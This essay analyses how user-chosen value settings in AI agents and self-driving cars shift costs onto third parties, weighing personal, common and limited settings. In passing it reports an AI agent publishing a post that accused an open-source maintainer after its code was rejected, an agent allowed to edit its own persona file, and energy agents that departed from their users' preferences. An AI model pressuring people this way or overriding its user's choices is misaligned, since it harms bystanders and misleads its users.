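# Third-party harms from user-set values in AI agents that share a system

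## How one user's setting becomes another person's cost

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions on a person's behalf, such as driving a car, buying electricity or contributing code to a project. Users can adjust the priorities of many agents, making them hurry, economise, argue or give way. A value setting is any adjustable instruction, weight or profile that determines how an agent ranks competing goals or people's interests. Agents often act in a shared system, which is infrastructure, a market or a platform where one user's actions change what others pay or can do. In such a system, a setting that suits one person can slow down or endanger others, or cost them money, even though they had no part in choosing it. People disagree about who should control these settings.

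Tesla's cars already offer such a choice. Their *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* system steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human watches the road, and the owner's manual lists five speed profiles for it. Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Chill stays in slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and also changes lanes often. The driver switches profiles by rolling a button on the steering wheel, and the car keeps the setting for the next trip.

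Tesla released its Mad Max driver-assistance mode around 16 October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). Within days, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was asking the company about it because people had posted on social media that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* that Tesla had reposted a message recommending the mode to anyone running late. A driver who is running late saves minutes by using it, but someone in the next lane may have to brake for the extra lane change without having chosen the setting or gained any time.

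### How users set an agent's values

The most accessible way to set an agent's values is to write them in plain language. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's anonymous operator later published its persona file, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints. The file contains no technical tricks. The operator had written that the agent was a "scientific programming God", should not stand down, and should champion free speech. He had also invited the agent to edit the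 file, so its values on a given day may not have been the ones he wrote.

A number can set an agent's behaviour more precisely than a named profile. If an agent minimises a score, the user can change how much each item in the score counts. In the United States, Tesla has replaced a numerical setting with profiles. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the steering-wheel control that once set an exact speed offset now switches between named profiles, and more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. InsideEVs reports that the European version has numerical maximum-speed settings instead. A number is easier to inspect, but it may cover only one of the behaviours that a profile changes together.

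Developers usually set an agent's values in training, before the user arrives, by rewarding some behaviour and correcting other behaviour. Some methods, however, draw on the user. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, mention inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's objectives from their behaviour. With this method, people can set an agent's values without intending to.

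Finally, a filter can check each action against fixed conditions before the agent carries it out. An earlier Tesla feature, the "rolling stop", let a car pass through an all-way stop without halting. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the driver had to enable it in the profile settings, and the car had to be moving below 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla knew of no collisions from the feature but recalled the software anyway, announcing in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that an update from February 2022 would switch the feature off. This replaced an option with a limit, a boundary on value settings that the user cannot move. Limits can also differ by country. When The Driven tried the system in Australia in June 2026, the control offered Sloth,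 Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max.

### The weight on others

To compare settings as different as a persona file and a speed profile, it helps to reduce them to one quantity. Let w be the weight on others: the number by which an agent multiplies other people's costs before adding them to its user's. The agent then picks the action that minimises

user's cost + w × (sum of everyone else's costs).

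At w = 0 the agent ignores everyone but its user, and at w = 1 it counts everyone equally. A selfish setting has w at or near 0, and an altruistic setting has w clearly above 0.

The people on the right-hand side of that sum are third parties. A third party is anyone affected by an agent's action who neither owns the agent nor agreed to the action, including other users of the same system. Third parties bear an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not agree to it and is not compensated or charged for it.

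Suppose an action gains the user 10 and makes four other people lose 5 each. The agent compares the gain of 10 with w × 20, so it acts only if w is below 0.5. In general, the threshold is the user's gain divided by the total loss to others, so the same setting can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. If forty people lost 5 each, the threshold would fall to 0.05. An agent with w = 0.3 would act when four people bear the loss but not when forty do, while one with w = 0.03 would act in both cases and do ten times as much damage in the larger one. The agent also has to know about the losses. If it notices only two of the four people it affects, it counts a loss of 10 instead of 20 and acts even at w = 0.9.

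Now let all five people have agents, each with the same action available. This could be five cars cutting into one exit lane or, with smaller numbers, two households whose agents both pick the cheapest hour for electricity. One user's net result depends on what the other four agents do:

| | Other four hold back | Other four act |
|---|---|---|
| User's agent holds back | 0 | −20 |
| User's agent acts | +10 | −10 |

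Acting leaves a user 10 better off than holding back, whatever the other agents do. If all five users care only about their own results, all five agents act and everybody loses 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can do better, by their own measure, by changing only their own choice. A user whose agent alone held back would lose 20 instead of 10. It is also a social dilemma, because each user's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone than if every agent held back, in which case nobody would lose anything.

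Altruistic settings can remove the dilemma among the agents, but users can still change those settings. With w = 0.6 in all five agents, every agent holds back, and this is each agent's best choice by its own weighted measure. A user who then resets w to 0 gains 10 and leaves the others worse off. If four users do so, each of them loses 5 overall, while the last altruistic user loses 20. Whether users would do this depends on how much they themselves care about the others, which cannot be determined by arithmetic.

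The single number w treats all third parties alike, whereas the Rawlsian welfare function, one of several that Korinek and Balwit discuss, ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Nor can w easily represent duties, such as a rule against lying that holds even when a lie would lower total costs. MJ Rathbun's persona file also gave no value for w. For a written setting like this, an observer can at best estimate w from how the agent behaves.

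### Direct and social alignment

Researchers often call an AI system "aligned" without specifying with whom. Korinek and Balwit say a system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people, and social alignment if it pursues society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, a developer's recommendation model increases political polarisation. Even if the software and the damage are the same, the kind of failure depends on what the developer wants. If he wanted engagement without polarisation but gave the model too narrow a goal, direct alignment failed. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed.

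A car that weaves through traffic because its driver picked the Mad Max setting may be perfectly aligned in the direct sense. The MJ Rathbun case is harder to classify. The operator says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. If that is true, the post was a failure of direct alignment as well as social alignment.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they note that these could be different parties. This is usually the case when users set the values. The developer decides which settings exist and the user picks one, so each can blame the other when a third party complains. In its statement on Mad Max, NHTSA said, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

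A socially aligned agent may still harm third parties. Korinek and Balwit want systems to take externalities properly into account, which doesn't mean reducing them all to zero. Their example is a system that displaces some jobs but creates enough value to be worth having. In the five-person case, if each of the four others loses 2 instead of 5, their total loss is 8. That is less than the gain of 10, so an agent with w = 1 goes ahead, and each of the four is still worse off by 2. The weight changes what the agent does, but only a separate payment from the user would compensate the others for their loss.

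Society has decided to allow some externalities. A company that improves its AI system will take customers from its rival. Korinek and Balwit count this as a large negative externality, but one that existing norms permit so long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. So harm to third parties does not by itself show that a setting is wrong.

Setting w = 1 everywhere would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as a cost and how much it counts. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking, short of letting one person dictate. They settle for a partial ranking. A socially aligned system must respect the choices on which society broadly agrees. Elsewhere, people may agree to leave one another free or keep arguing until an institution decides. Korinek and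 Balwit write that even a perfectly altruistic operator who misjudges what others want "would become a dictator". This seems to mean that the weight matters less than the estimate of costs it multiplies, at least once w is well above 0.

### Who bears the harm, and what causes it

The most obvious victims are other users of the same system, such as the driver in the next lane or Shambaugh, who worked on the same code-hosting platform as the agent that attacked him. They may have agents of their own and can respond by changing their settings, which is how a social dilemma starts.

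People outside the system have no setting to adjust. They are like someone who lives beside a busy road and hears the traffic without being part of it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that developers should design assistants with non-users in mind, and that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

A setting can also later hurt the person who chose it. Drivers have received speeding tickets while Tesla's software was driving, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that users could become unhealthily dependent on their assistants. Because the user's later self is not a third party, a limit that protects it needs a different justification from one that protects strangers, for anyone who accepts the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's rule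 that only harm to others justifies coercion.

A harm may have nothing to do with the setting, whoever bears it. The harm a setting causes is the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened under another setting the user could have chosen. In the original example, the loss of 20 disappears once w rises above 0.5, so the setting causes all of it. In the version where each person loses 2, no w between 0 and 1 prevents the loss.

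The distinction is harder to draw when the agent is faulty. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025, before Mad Max came out. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 58 reports, mostly of cars running red lights or entering opposing lanes, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Mad Max cannot explain those incidents, and although Hurry might explain some, the regulator gave no breakdown by profile. In December NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which requires 33 items of information about every incident, including the software version and the vehicle's speed at the first alert. The speed profile is not among them, but the vehicle logs that NHTSA also demanded might reveal it.

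Road tests in Belgium point more clearly to a defect. In *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, Landymore (2026) reported that the safety group Johanna.be found that the system averaged 44 km/h in 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones it tested and displayed the wrong limit in 90 percent of them. A setting that holds a car to the speed limit does not protect anyone if the software has the limit wrong. Restricting users' choices would not fix that error, so such cases are not evidence for restrictions.

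### Four views on who should control the setting

Some people would let each user choose the setting, arguing that the agent acts for the user and the user answers for the results. Others would require every agent in the system to use the same value setting, so that nobody can gain by being more selfish than the rest. A compromise is to let users choose their own settings within fixed limits that protect third parties. Still others think authorities should govern the shared system instead of the agents, using prices, quotas or added capacity to give even selfish agents a reason to hold back.

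These views rest partly on different values, but also on different factual assumptions. Leaving the choice to users looks much safer if most people pick altruistic settings when strangers would bear the harm, and if a few selfish agents cannot do most of the damage. A common setting is worth imposing only if agents with a higher w leave others better off, which is not guaranteed when many of them react to the same signal at once. Limits work only if someone can tell what setting an agent is running and whether it behaves accordingly. Governing the system requires someone to measure the harm and attach a price or a rule to it, which is feasible for a kilowatt-hour used at six in the evening and much less so for a blog post about a volunteer.

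## The case for leaving the setting to the user

A personal setting is a value setting that each user chooses freely. Lawyers and philosophers developed much of the case for it by considering self-driving cars that cannot avoid a crash and must put either the passenger or someone else at risk. Most agents will never face such a choice, but the example makes the third party's loss hard to dismiss as minor.

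### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a self-driving car with a three-position dial. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people. In egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths. The passenger sets the dial in advance and can change it later, for instance when there is a child on board.

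The proposal also includes a continuous version of the setting, since a car can rarely be sure who will die. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose the passenger chooses x = 0.6. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score only 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

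Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, so the knob is another way of setting w, the weight on others, with w = (1 − x)/x. Impartial mode is w = 1, and altruistic mode goes beyond that, ranking strangers above the passenger. The ratio also has a concrete meaning. If staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian, the car will do it anyway whenever swerving would expose the passenger to a risk of death greater than w:

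| Knob position (x) | Weight on others (w) | Risk to the passenger above which the car kills the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | None (a tie at 100%) |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept a setting of 0.95, at which the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk. They would let each legal system decide how much selfishness to allow, and they think a manufacturer whose knob permits an illegal choice should be liable along with the passenger.

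### How the knob moves responsibility

A human driver who kills pedestrians to save his own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would excuse a programmer for choosing several deaths over one. With the knob, the passenger whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence may apply again. It would cover only criminal liability, so the passenger might still owe damages, and insurers would presumably charge more for settings that put the passenger first.

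The knob does not restore one excuse that a human driver has. A driver who runs into several people instead of steering into one bystander can say that he let deaths happen and did not actively kill anyone. Contissa and colleagues deny the user of a knob this distinction, because going straight is then as much a chosen behaviour as swerving. Since the passenger's life is not at stake in that case, they would have the car minimise deaths whatever the knob's position.

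The necessity defence supports the user's discretion only when the user is in danger, so it often doesn't apply outside crashes. A driver who picks the Mad Max setting because he is late is in no danger, and neither is a household whose agent buys electricity at the busiest hour. If they should be free to choose, it must be for more general reasons.

### The general arguments and the third party

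People reasonably disagree about how much they owe to strangers, and no one has proved which answer is right. A state that imposed one answer would take sides in a moral dispute among its citizens. Even Bracanović, who rejects personal settings in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks a compulsory setting would suspend people's ethical judgement in the situations where they may need it most.

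People who disagree about religion can each follow their own, but a user's setting also decides what happens to a pedestrian who may hold the opposite view. Himmelreich, an ethicist who writes about everyday driving by autonomous cars, holds that a city needs to agree on an answer to questions that concern everyone in it. I don't think this rules out all variation, because someone who sets w above 1 takes on extra risk for strangers, who have little reason to object. Disagreement is a good reason to allow a w above 1, but a much weaker reason to allow a w near 0.

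The argument from responsibility is that whoever is accountable for an act should be the one to choose it. *Customizable Ethics Settings* makes this case at length.

The "responsibility gap" in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020) refers to cases where someone could have prevented a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. If makers must offer a setting and users must choose one, each has a definite duty, and an injured person knows whom to pursue.

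Holding the user responsible helps a pedestrian with a broken leg, but it does much less for forty drivers who each lose a minute, since none of them will sue or find out whose setting delayed them. Responsibility also doesn't require a free choice of setting, just as drivers are responsible for speeding even though they did not choose the speed limit.

Defenders of personal settings also object to letting the manufacturer decide. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) reports the philosopher Jason Millar's view that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's ethical outlook. A factory setting makes it a proxy for the company's outlook instead. Contissa and colleagues add that factory settings would not protect pedestrians, because manufacturers would compete to protect passengers, who buy the cars. A possible sign of this came in 2016, when a Mercedes representative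 said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. According to Nyholm, he retracted the remark after an outcry.

The pedestrian has no obvious reason to prefer the owner's ethics to the company's. Having one company decide may even have an advantage. In the Mercedes episode, the public could see the policy and complain about it, which would be much harder with a million private settings. The company also keeps plenty of influence when users choose the setting. Tesla, for example, designed all five speed profiles and picked the default.

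The argument that I find hardest for critics to dismiss is about participation.

Contissa and colleagues warn that many people may refuse to use self-driving cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and so give up their safety benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm to other people is 10 from a human-driven car, 6 from a self-driving car with a selfish setting, and 4 from one with a compulsory altruistic setting. If everyone switches to a self-driving car when free to choose the setting, and every user chooses the selfish one, the harm is 6 per car. If the compulsory setting makes 40 percent of people keep driving themselves, the average harm is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. With these figures, free choice is better for other people if more than a third of people would refuse the compulsory setting.

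Unlike the others, this argument is based directly on the third party's interests. It depends on how many people a compulsory setting would deter, which Contissa and colleagues do not estimate, and it works only when the agent replaces something worse. Matplotlib's volunteers, for example, would have lost nothing if MJ Rathbun's operator had decided not to run the agent.

None of this means that the third party has consented. Bracanović points out that a customer can presume that a delivery driver consents to bring a pizza, but not that the driver consents to be run over so that the customer's car avoids hitting a truck. He thinks a compulsory setting has the same defect, because it also sacrifices people who never agreed, and concludes that cars should have no rule for choosing between lives. The lack of consent therefore does not by itself favour a compulsory setting over a personal one.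 Another objection is that free choice pushes even well-meaning users towards selfish settings, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The comparison with driving and trade

A natural reply is that people already make such choices without asking everyone affected. Drivers decide how closely to follow the car in front, and traders take customers from rivals. An agent with a personal setting would only carry out decisions its user was already entitled to make.

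Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that a driver in an emergency has a split second to react, whereas people decide how a self-driving car will respond long before any emergency, as a form of contingency planning. The user therefore cannot use panic as an excuse. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* treats the same fact as an advantage, because a setting lets people reflect where a driver could only react. Both points seem right, since a considered choice expresses someone's values better and is also harder to excuse.

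A user who plans ahead is also choosing for every trip the setting will cover. Suppose a setting adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per trip of injuring a stranger. On any one trip, the user can reasonably expect to injure no one. Over 5,000 trips, the chance of at least one injury is about 5 percent, and if 100,000 people use the setting that often, they will injure about 5,000 strangers. Someone who sets a policy has to justify the risk of the whole series, and the small risk on each trip is a poor defence.

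People already fix policies in advance without agents, for example by buying a heavier car or leaving standing orders with a broker, so setting an agent's values differs from ordinary life only in degree. But traffic law and market rules limit those ordinary choices, so the comparison supports giving users about as much freedom as the rules leave drivers and investors.

### Whether a configured agent expresses its user's values

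All of these arguments except the one about participation assume that the agent does what its user values. This is already doubtful when the setting is a knob, since a user who picks 0.95 to protect his family may not realise that he has chosen a pedestrian's certain death over a 10 percent risk to himself. For agents that people configure in words, there is now some direct evidence on whether the assumption holds.

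In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in household energy decisions. He recruited them through an online panel and chose them to vary in age, gender, home technology and experience with AI. GPT-5 wrote a description of each participant from their answers to a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered energy questions, and compared their answers with the agent's. When the answers differed significantly, Fell used the participant's comments to revise the description and, if time allowed, repeated the comparison. The participants and their agents then separately answered a survey with five new scenarios.

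Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. The agents' answers to the new scenarios matched their users' answers much less consistently. Some agents always took the same side as their user, while at least one almost always took the opposite side. Agents did best where participants largely agreed with one another, and where knowing the individual therefore mattered least. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though some participants did, and they were more likely than participants to express strong support or opposition.

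One scenario directly relevant to shared systems proposed charging all electric cars 25 percent more slowly during long periods of low renewable generation, to help avoid blackouts. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. The users worried that they might need the car urgently. The agents, which had no information about their users' driving, stressed the benefits to the grid.

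On this question, the agents seem to have given more weight to others than their users did. That might be good for third parties, but it is not what the users chose. The result also weakens the complaint about makers imposing their ethics, because a personal description may leave the underlying model's tendencies in place. Fell suggests that those tendencies come from the training data and developers' later adjustments. A user who sees only one agent cannot tell that thousands of others have the same tendencies.

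Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had helped to build their agents and saw them tested on only a few questions, usually with a good result in the end. People also tend to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, and some participants may have liked an answer because it made them look considerate. Sometimes users shifted their views towards the agent's. After reading the agent's answer, one participant who had opposed automated control of appliances decided that their real objection was to control by third parties.

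The study had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their input, so it cannot show that participation caused the overtrust. It used one model and 12 people, and the agents only answered questions. Some mismatch between participants and their agents is also expected, because people answer the same question differently at different times, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Still, participants rated their agents without seeing the agents' answers to the new scenarios, so their confidence is weak evidence that the agents would act as they wished.

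This is a problem for the argument from responsibility, because it is fair to hold a user responsible for deploying an agent, but harder to say that he chose a decision he would have opposed. Fell proposes limiting agents to actions where tests have shown a good match, and the participants initially wanted agents that would advise them and act only with permission. Fell doubts that this would catch every mistake, because part of an agent's appeal was not having to deal with energy decisions at all.

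## The case for one common setting

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that all self-driving cars should have the same setting for crashes they cannot avoid. As Nyholm explains, they argue that everyone has a self-interested reason to want all cars to minimise harm, because each person is then most likely to survive. This argument does not rely on any duty to strangers. If people could choose their own settings, they would protect their own lives, and all of them would be less safe.

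### How self-protection defeats itself

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises Gogoll and Müller's example. Two people share one car and a third travels alone in another, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars are about to crash, and one of them can determine which car's occupants die. If cars protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, since the car in control is as likely to kill two people as one. If cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies, so the expected number falls to 1 and each person's risk of dying falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

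Johanna, the driver in the example, controls only her own setting. Assuming that it governs whichever car she is in, her risk of dying in such a crash is:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting matters only when her own car is in control. Self-protection then always saves her, while minimising deaths kills her if she is alone. Choosing self-protection therefore lowers her risk by 1/6, whatever the others choose. But everyone else has the same reason to choose it, and their self-protection raises her risk by 1/3.

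Some people would start with the less selfish setting, but Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller expect them to switch once they realise that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. They propose that the state impose an industry standard on manufacturers: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Johanna gives up the 1/6 she could gain by being selfish but avoids the 1/3 she would lose through other people's selfishness. Gogoll and Müller therefore think the rule is in her considered interest, even though she would not follow it if left to herself.

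Owners still have an incentive to deviate from a compulsory setting. In the payoffs in Sell's thesis, *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (2023), an owner who secretly switches to self-protection goes from 8 points to 10, although the thesis claims that no car would have an incentive to deviate. A common setting therefore works only if someone can stop owners from changing it.

### When the argument fails

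The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if everyone ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: protecting oneself while others minimise deaths, everyone minimising deaths, everyone protecting themselves, and minimising deaths while others protect themselves. Sell gives these outcomes 10, 8, 4 and 0 points. People must also be unable to base their choice on what others choose, which is realistic for strangers who meet once on a road.

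If mutual self-protection is the worst outcome, the game is "chicken", named after two drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves. Sell's version gives each driver 0 points if neither yields, and 4 to a driver who yields alone. A driver facing a selfish opponent now does better by yielding, so there is no reason to expect everyone to end up selfish. Two cars heading for the same gap in traffic may be in this position.

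The ranking also changes if risks are unequal. Suppose Johanna always drives alone. Whenever she is about to crash with a car carrying two people, she is certain to die under the common rule but would have an even chance of surviving under universal self-protection. She might not know her seat on any particular future trip, but many commuters know that they usually drive alone. Asking them to ignore this may be fair, but it no longer appeals to their self-interest. Nyholm objects to starting from self-interest at all, because he thinks that after a crash people will want to know which moral value or principle justified the way it happened.

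Pedestrians raise a different problem, because a rule that only counts deaths would make a car swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save its two passengers, even though the pedestrian had nothing to do with the danger. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that a rule derived from self-interest and ignorance of one's position cannot take account of the difference between people who are "involved" in a dangerous situation and those who are "uninvolved". German ethics guidelines also refer to people "involved in the generation of mobility risks", and the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, asks whether this would always include a car's passengers. So people who agree on having a common setting may still disagree about what it should be.

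Caring about others can remove the dilemma. Johanna's setting matters only when she is alone and her car is in control, and self-protection then saves her life but kills two other people. If her w is above 0.5, she prefers to minimise deaths whatever anyone else does. Gogoll and Müller predict that moral drivers will give up, which assumes that people care less about others who do not reciprocate. If that is true, a common setting could work partly by reassuring moral drivers. Surveys of car buyers suggest that many people want others to have harm-minimising cars but prefer a self-protecting one for themselves, which fits a w below 0.5.

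Finally, the choice may hardly ever affect the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 1 in 20,000 chance of ever being in such a crash. Choosing self-protection then lowers Johanna's lifetime risk by 1 in 120,000, and she may not bother to open a menu for that. But if 100 million people chose self-protection, about 830 more of them would die than if they all chose to minimise deaths. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, points out that the small risks of left turns across oncoming traffic add up in the same way over a large fleet.

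When the choice matters this little to each owner, a harmless default might achieve most of what a compulsory setting would, since few people would bother to change it. But the temptation to be selfish is much stronger with everyday settings than in the crashes that Gogoll and Müller's argument addresses, because someone who picks Mad Max hopes to save time on every trip.

### Personal, mandatory or none

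Bracanović accepts that personal settings lead to more deaths but also rejects a mandatory setting. He describes a three-way choice among personal settings, a mandatory setting, and no ethics setting, meaning no pre-programmed rule for choosing between lives.

He assumes that personal settings will be mostly selfish. In Kantian terms, a selfish owner uses other people merely as a means of survival, and an owner who ranks lives by race or age is no better. In utilitarian terms, the owner is partial and more people die overall. Most of this argument applies only to selfish or prejudiced settings, so it does not count against an owner who chooses to take on extra risk for strangers.

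He objects that a mandatory setting sacrifices people who never agreed, whether or not a machine makes the decision. The objection would apply equally, he argues, to a committee of experts who could freeze time just before a crash and deliberate for as long as they liked without consulting the people whose lives are at stake. A referendum would not help either, because the majority can be wrong.

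He then argues that utilitarians should also object. Most of them reject killing a healthy hospital visitor to provide organs for five dying patients, because people would become afraid of hospitals. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" that picks organ donors at random, and noted that the terror would remain despite the fair selection. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would cause similar fear, because it too would kill people for being in the wrong place at the wrong time. Far more people use roads than visit hospitals when five patients need organs.

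The cases differ because the hospital visitor was safe until the doctors intervened, whereas people in two colliding cars are already in danger, and some of them will die whatever the rule is. The comparison works better for the pedestrian on the pavement. Bracanović also infers that the dilemmas would be common from the number of people who use roads, but that number is weak evidence of how often a car has to choose between lives. He acknowledges that a mandatory setting might instead reduce fear by making traffic safer, and says he is not trying to settle the empirical question. Without an answer, though, a utilitarian has little reason to give up the lives that Bracanović admits a mandatory setting would save.

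He ranks having no setting second for saving lives, ahead of personal settings, but gives no calculation. In the three-person example, a car that chose at random would kill 1.5 people on average, as many as a selfish one. Having no setting saves more lives than selfish settings only if the people outside the car making the choice usually outnumber those inside it.

A car without a setting still has to respond to a dilemma somehow. If it always brakes in a straight line, its designers have adopted a common policy that determines who gets hit, even if the software never compares two lives. The German guidelines say that designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, which would make them rarer. Nyholm, however, calls it "deeply irresponsible" to plan only for the easy cases and hope that hard ones will seldom occur.

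Agents that face ordinary trade-offs are even less able to do without a setting. An agent that buys electricity has to choose an hour. If its score includes only the user's bill, then w is 0, whether or not anyone chose that value. An agent built on a language model will follow tendencies from its training when its instructions don't cover a case, as some of Fell's household agents seem to have done. In both cases, taking the setting away from the user leaves the developer's choice in place.

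A developer could try to avoid this by only forbidding certain actions. *Normative alignment*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such constraints are often brittle in open-world environments, and that agents need positive values that depend on context. If so, a common setting for general agents would have to be longer than a rule for minimising deaths.

### Common values for agents in general

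Some advocates of common values for AI agents argue that an agent should not simply do whatever its user wants within the law, partly because lawmakers had human behaviour in mind. One person can legally mislead or exclude another, but doing so takes some time and effort, whereas agents can do the same to thousands of people with very little of either.

They also point to coordination failures like the one between Johanna and the other drivers. Suppose people's agents rely on online reviews of employers when looking for jobs. A few companies tell their agents to post false bad reviews of competitors, and other companies do the same to avoid falling behind. Soon the reviews are useless, and none of the companies has gained anything. If every agent refused to post false reviews, job seekers could trust the reviews again. This example fits most agents better than a car crash does, since the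 harm builds up from many small acts and no company can prevent it by restraining only its own agent.

Developers currently supply most of the common values. They have mainly tried to make their models harmless, which often lets a chatbot avoid taking sides. An agent that buys goods or negotiates for someone cannot avoid this so easily. It may have to choose between a cheap supplier and a disadvantaged one, or decide whether to withhold the truth on its user's behalf. As agents make more of these decisions, it becomes harder to justify letting a few companies choose the values behind them. These advocates want the values chosen through a process with broad public support, because following users' wishes could cause harm and developers' choices may lack legitimacy. In one such experiment, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI used public input to write principles for a language model.

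The argument supports some common values, but not identical settings for every agent. Reviews stay useful if all agents are honest, even if their owners disagree about wages or local shops. A legitimate process does not guarantee good values, as Bracanović says of referendums, but it gives people who lose the debate a reason to accept the result and a way to reopen the question later. Drivers and pedestrians have neither when a manufacturer decides alone.

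### When the common setting is wrong

The main objection to a common setting is that it can be wrong for everyone at once. Bracanović imagines a mandatory setting that counts health, age, profession, number of children and criminal record as well as lives. An error in those values would affect every road user in the country, and if the system learned its rules from data, officials might be unable to explain why it chose a particular victim.

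A simple model shows when uniformity is dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and any setting has a 10 percent chance of being seriously wrong. If users choose independently, about 100 agents will have a bad setting, and the number will almost never exceed 150. If all the agents share one setting, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them has a bad setting and a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 either way, so the two arrangements are equally harmful on average if each agent with a bad setting does the same amount of damage.

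On an overloaded power grid, each additional bad agent may do more damage than the last. If total harm grows with the square of the number of bad agents, the common setting causes about ten times as much harm on average. Even a well-chosen common setting can make similar agents crowd into the same option.

A common setting is safer, however, where a few bad agents are enough to ruin a system. If 50 dishonest agents make a review site worthless, independent choices will almost certainly ruin it, while a common setting has a 90 percent chance of keeping it useful. The danger of a uniform error is therefore a good argument against a common setting for electricity use, but not against a common rule of honesty.

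Defenders can also reply that personal settings are less independent than the model assumes. Many Tesla drivers will keep the default profile, and agents with different users may share one underlying language model. Letting users choose their settings may therefore protect less against a common error than it seems to. This reply is weaker where users change their settings and can see the results.

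A single shared setting is easier to correct than many settings chosen by individual users. Tesla, for example, removed its rolling-stop feature with one software update. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when every agent behaves the same way and there is nothing to compare it with. Regulators could preserve a comparison by trying a new setting in one city before requiring it elsewhere, or by letting countries adopt different ones. Within each city, no driver could gain by choosing a more selfish setting than the rest, and a bad setting would do limited damage while the regulator collected injury data.

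## The case for free choice within fixed limits

Most value settings can combine fixed limits with free choice. For example, a rule against false reviews still leaves users free to prefer any employer they like. The usual guide to where the limits belong is the harm principle, which holds that only harm to others justifies coercion. Under this principle, users may have their agents follow any diet or religion, but may not have them empty a neighbour's bank account. Gabriel and colleagues reach a similar limit for AI assistants. They regard an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user over society, which still allows some disadvantage to others.

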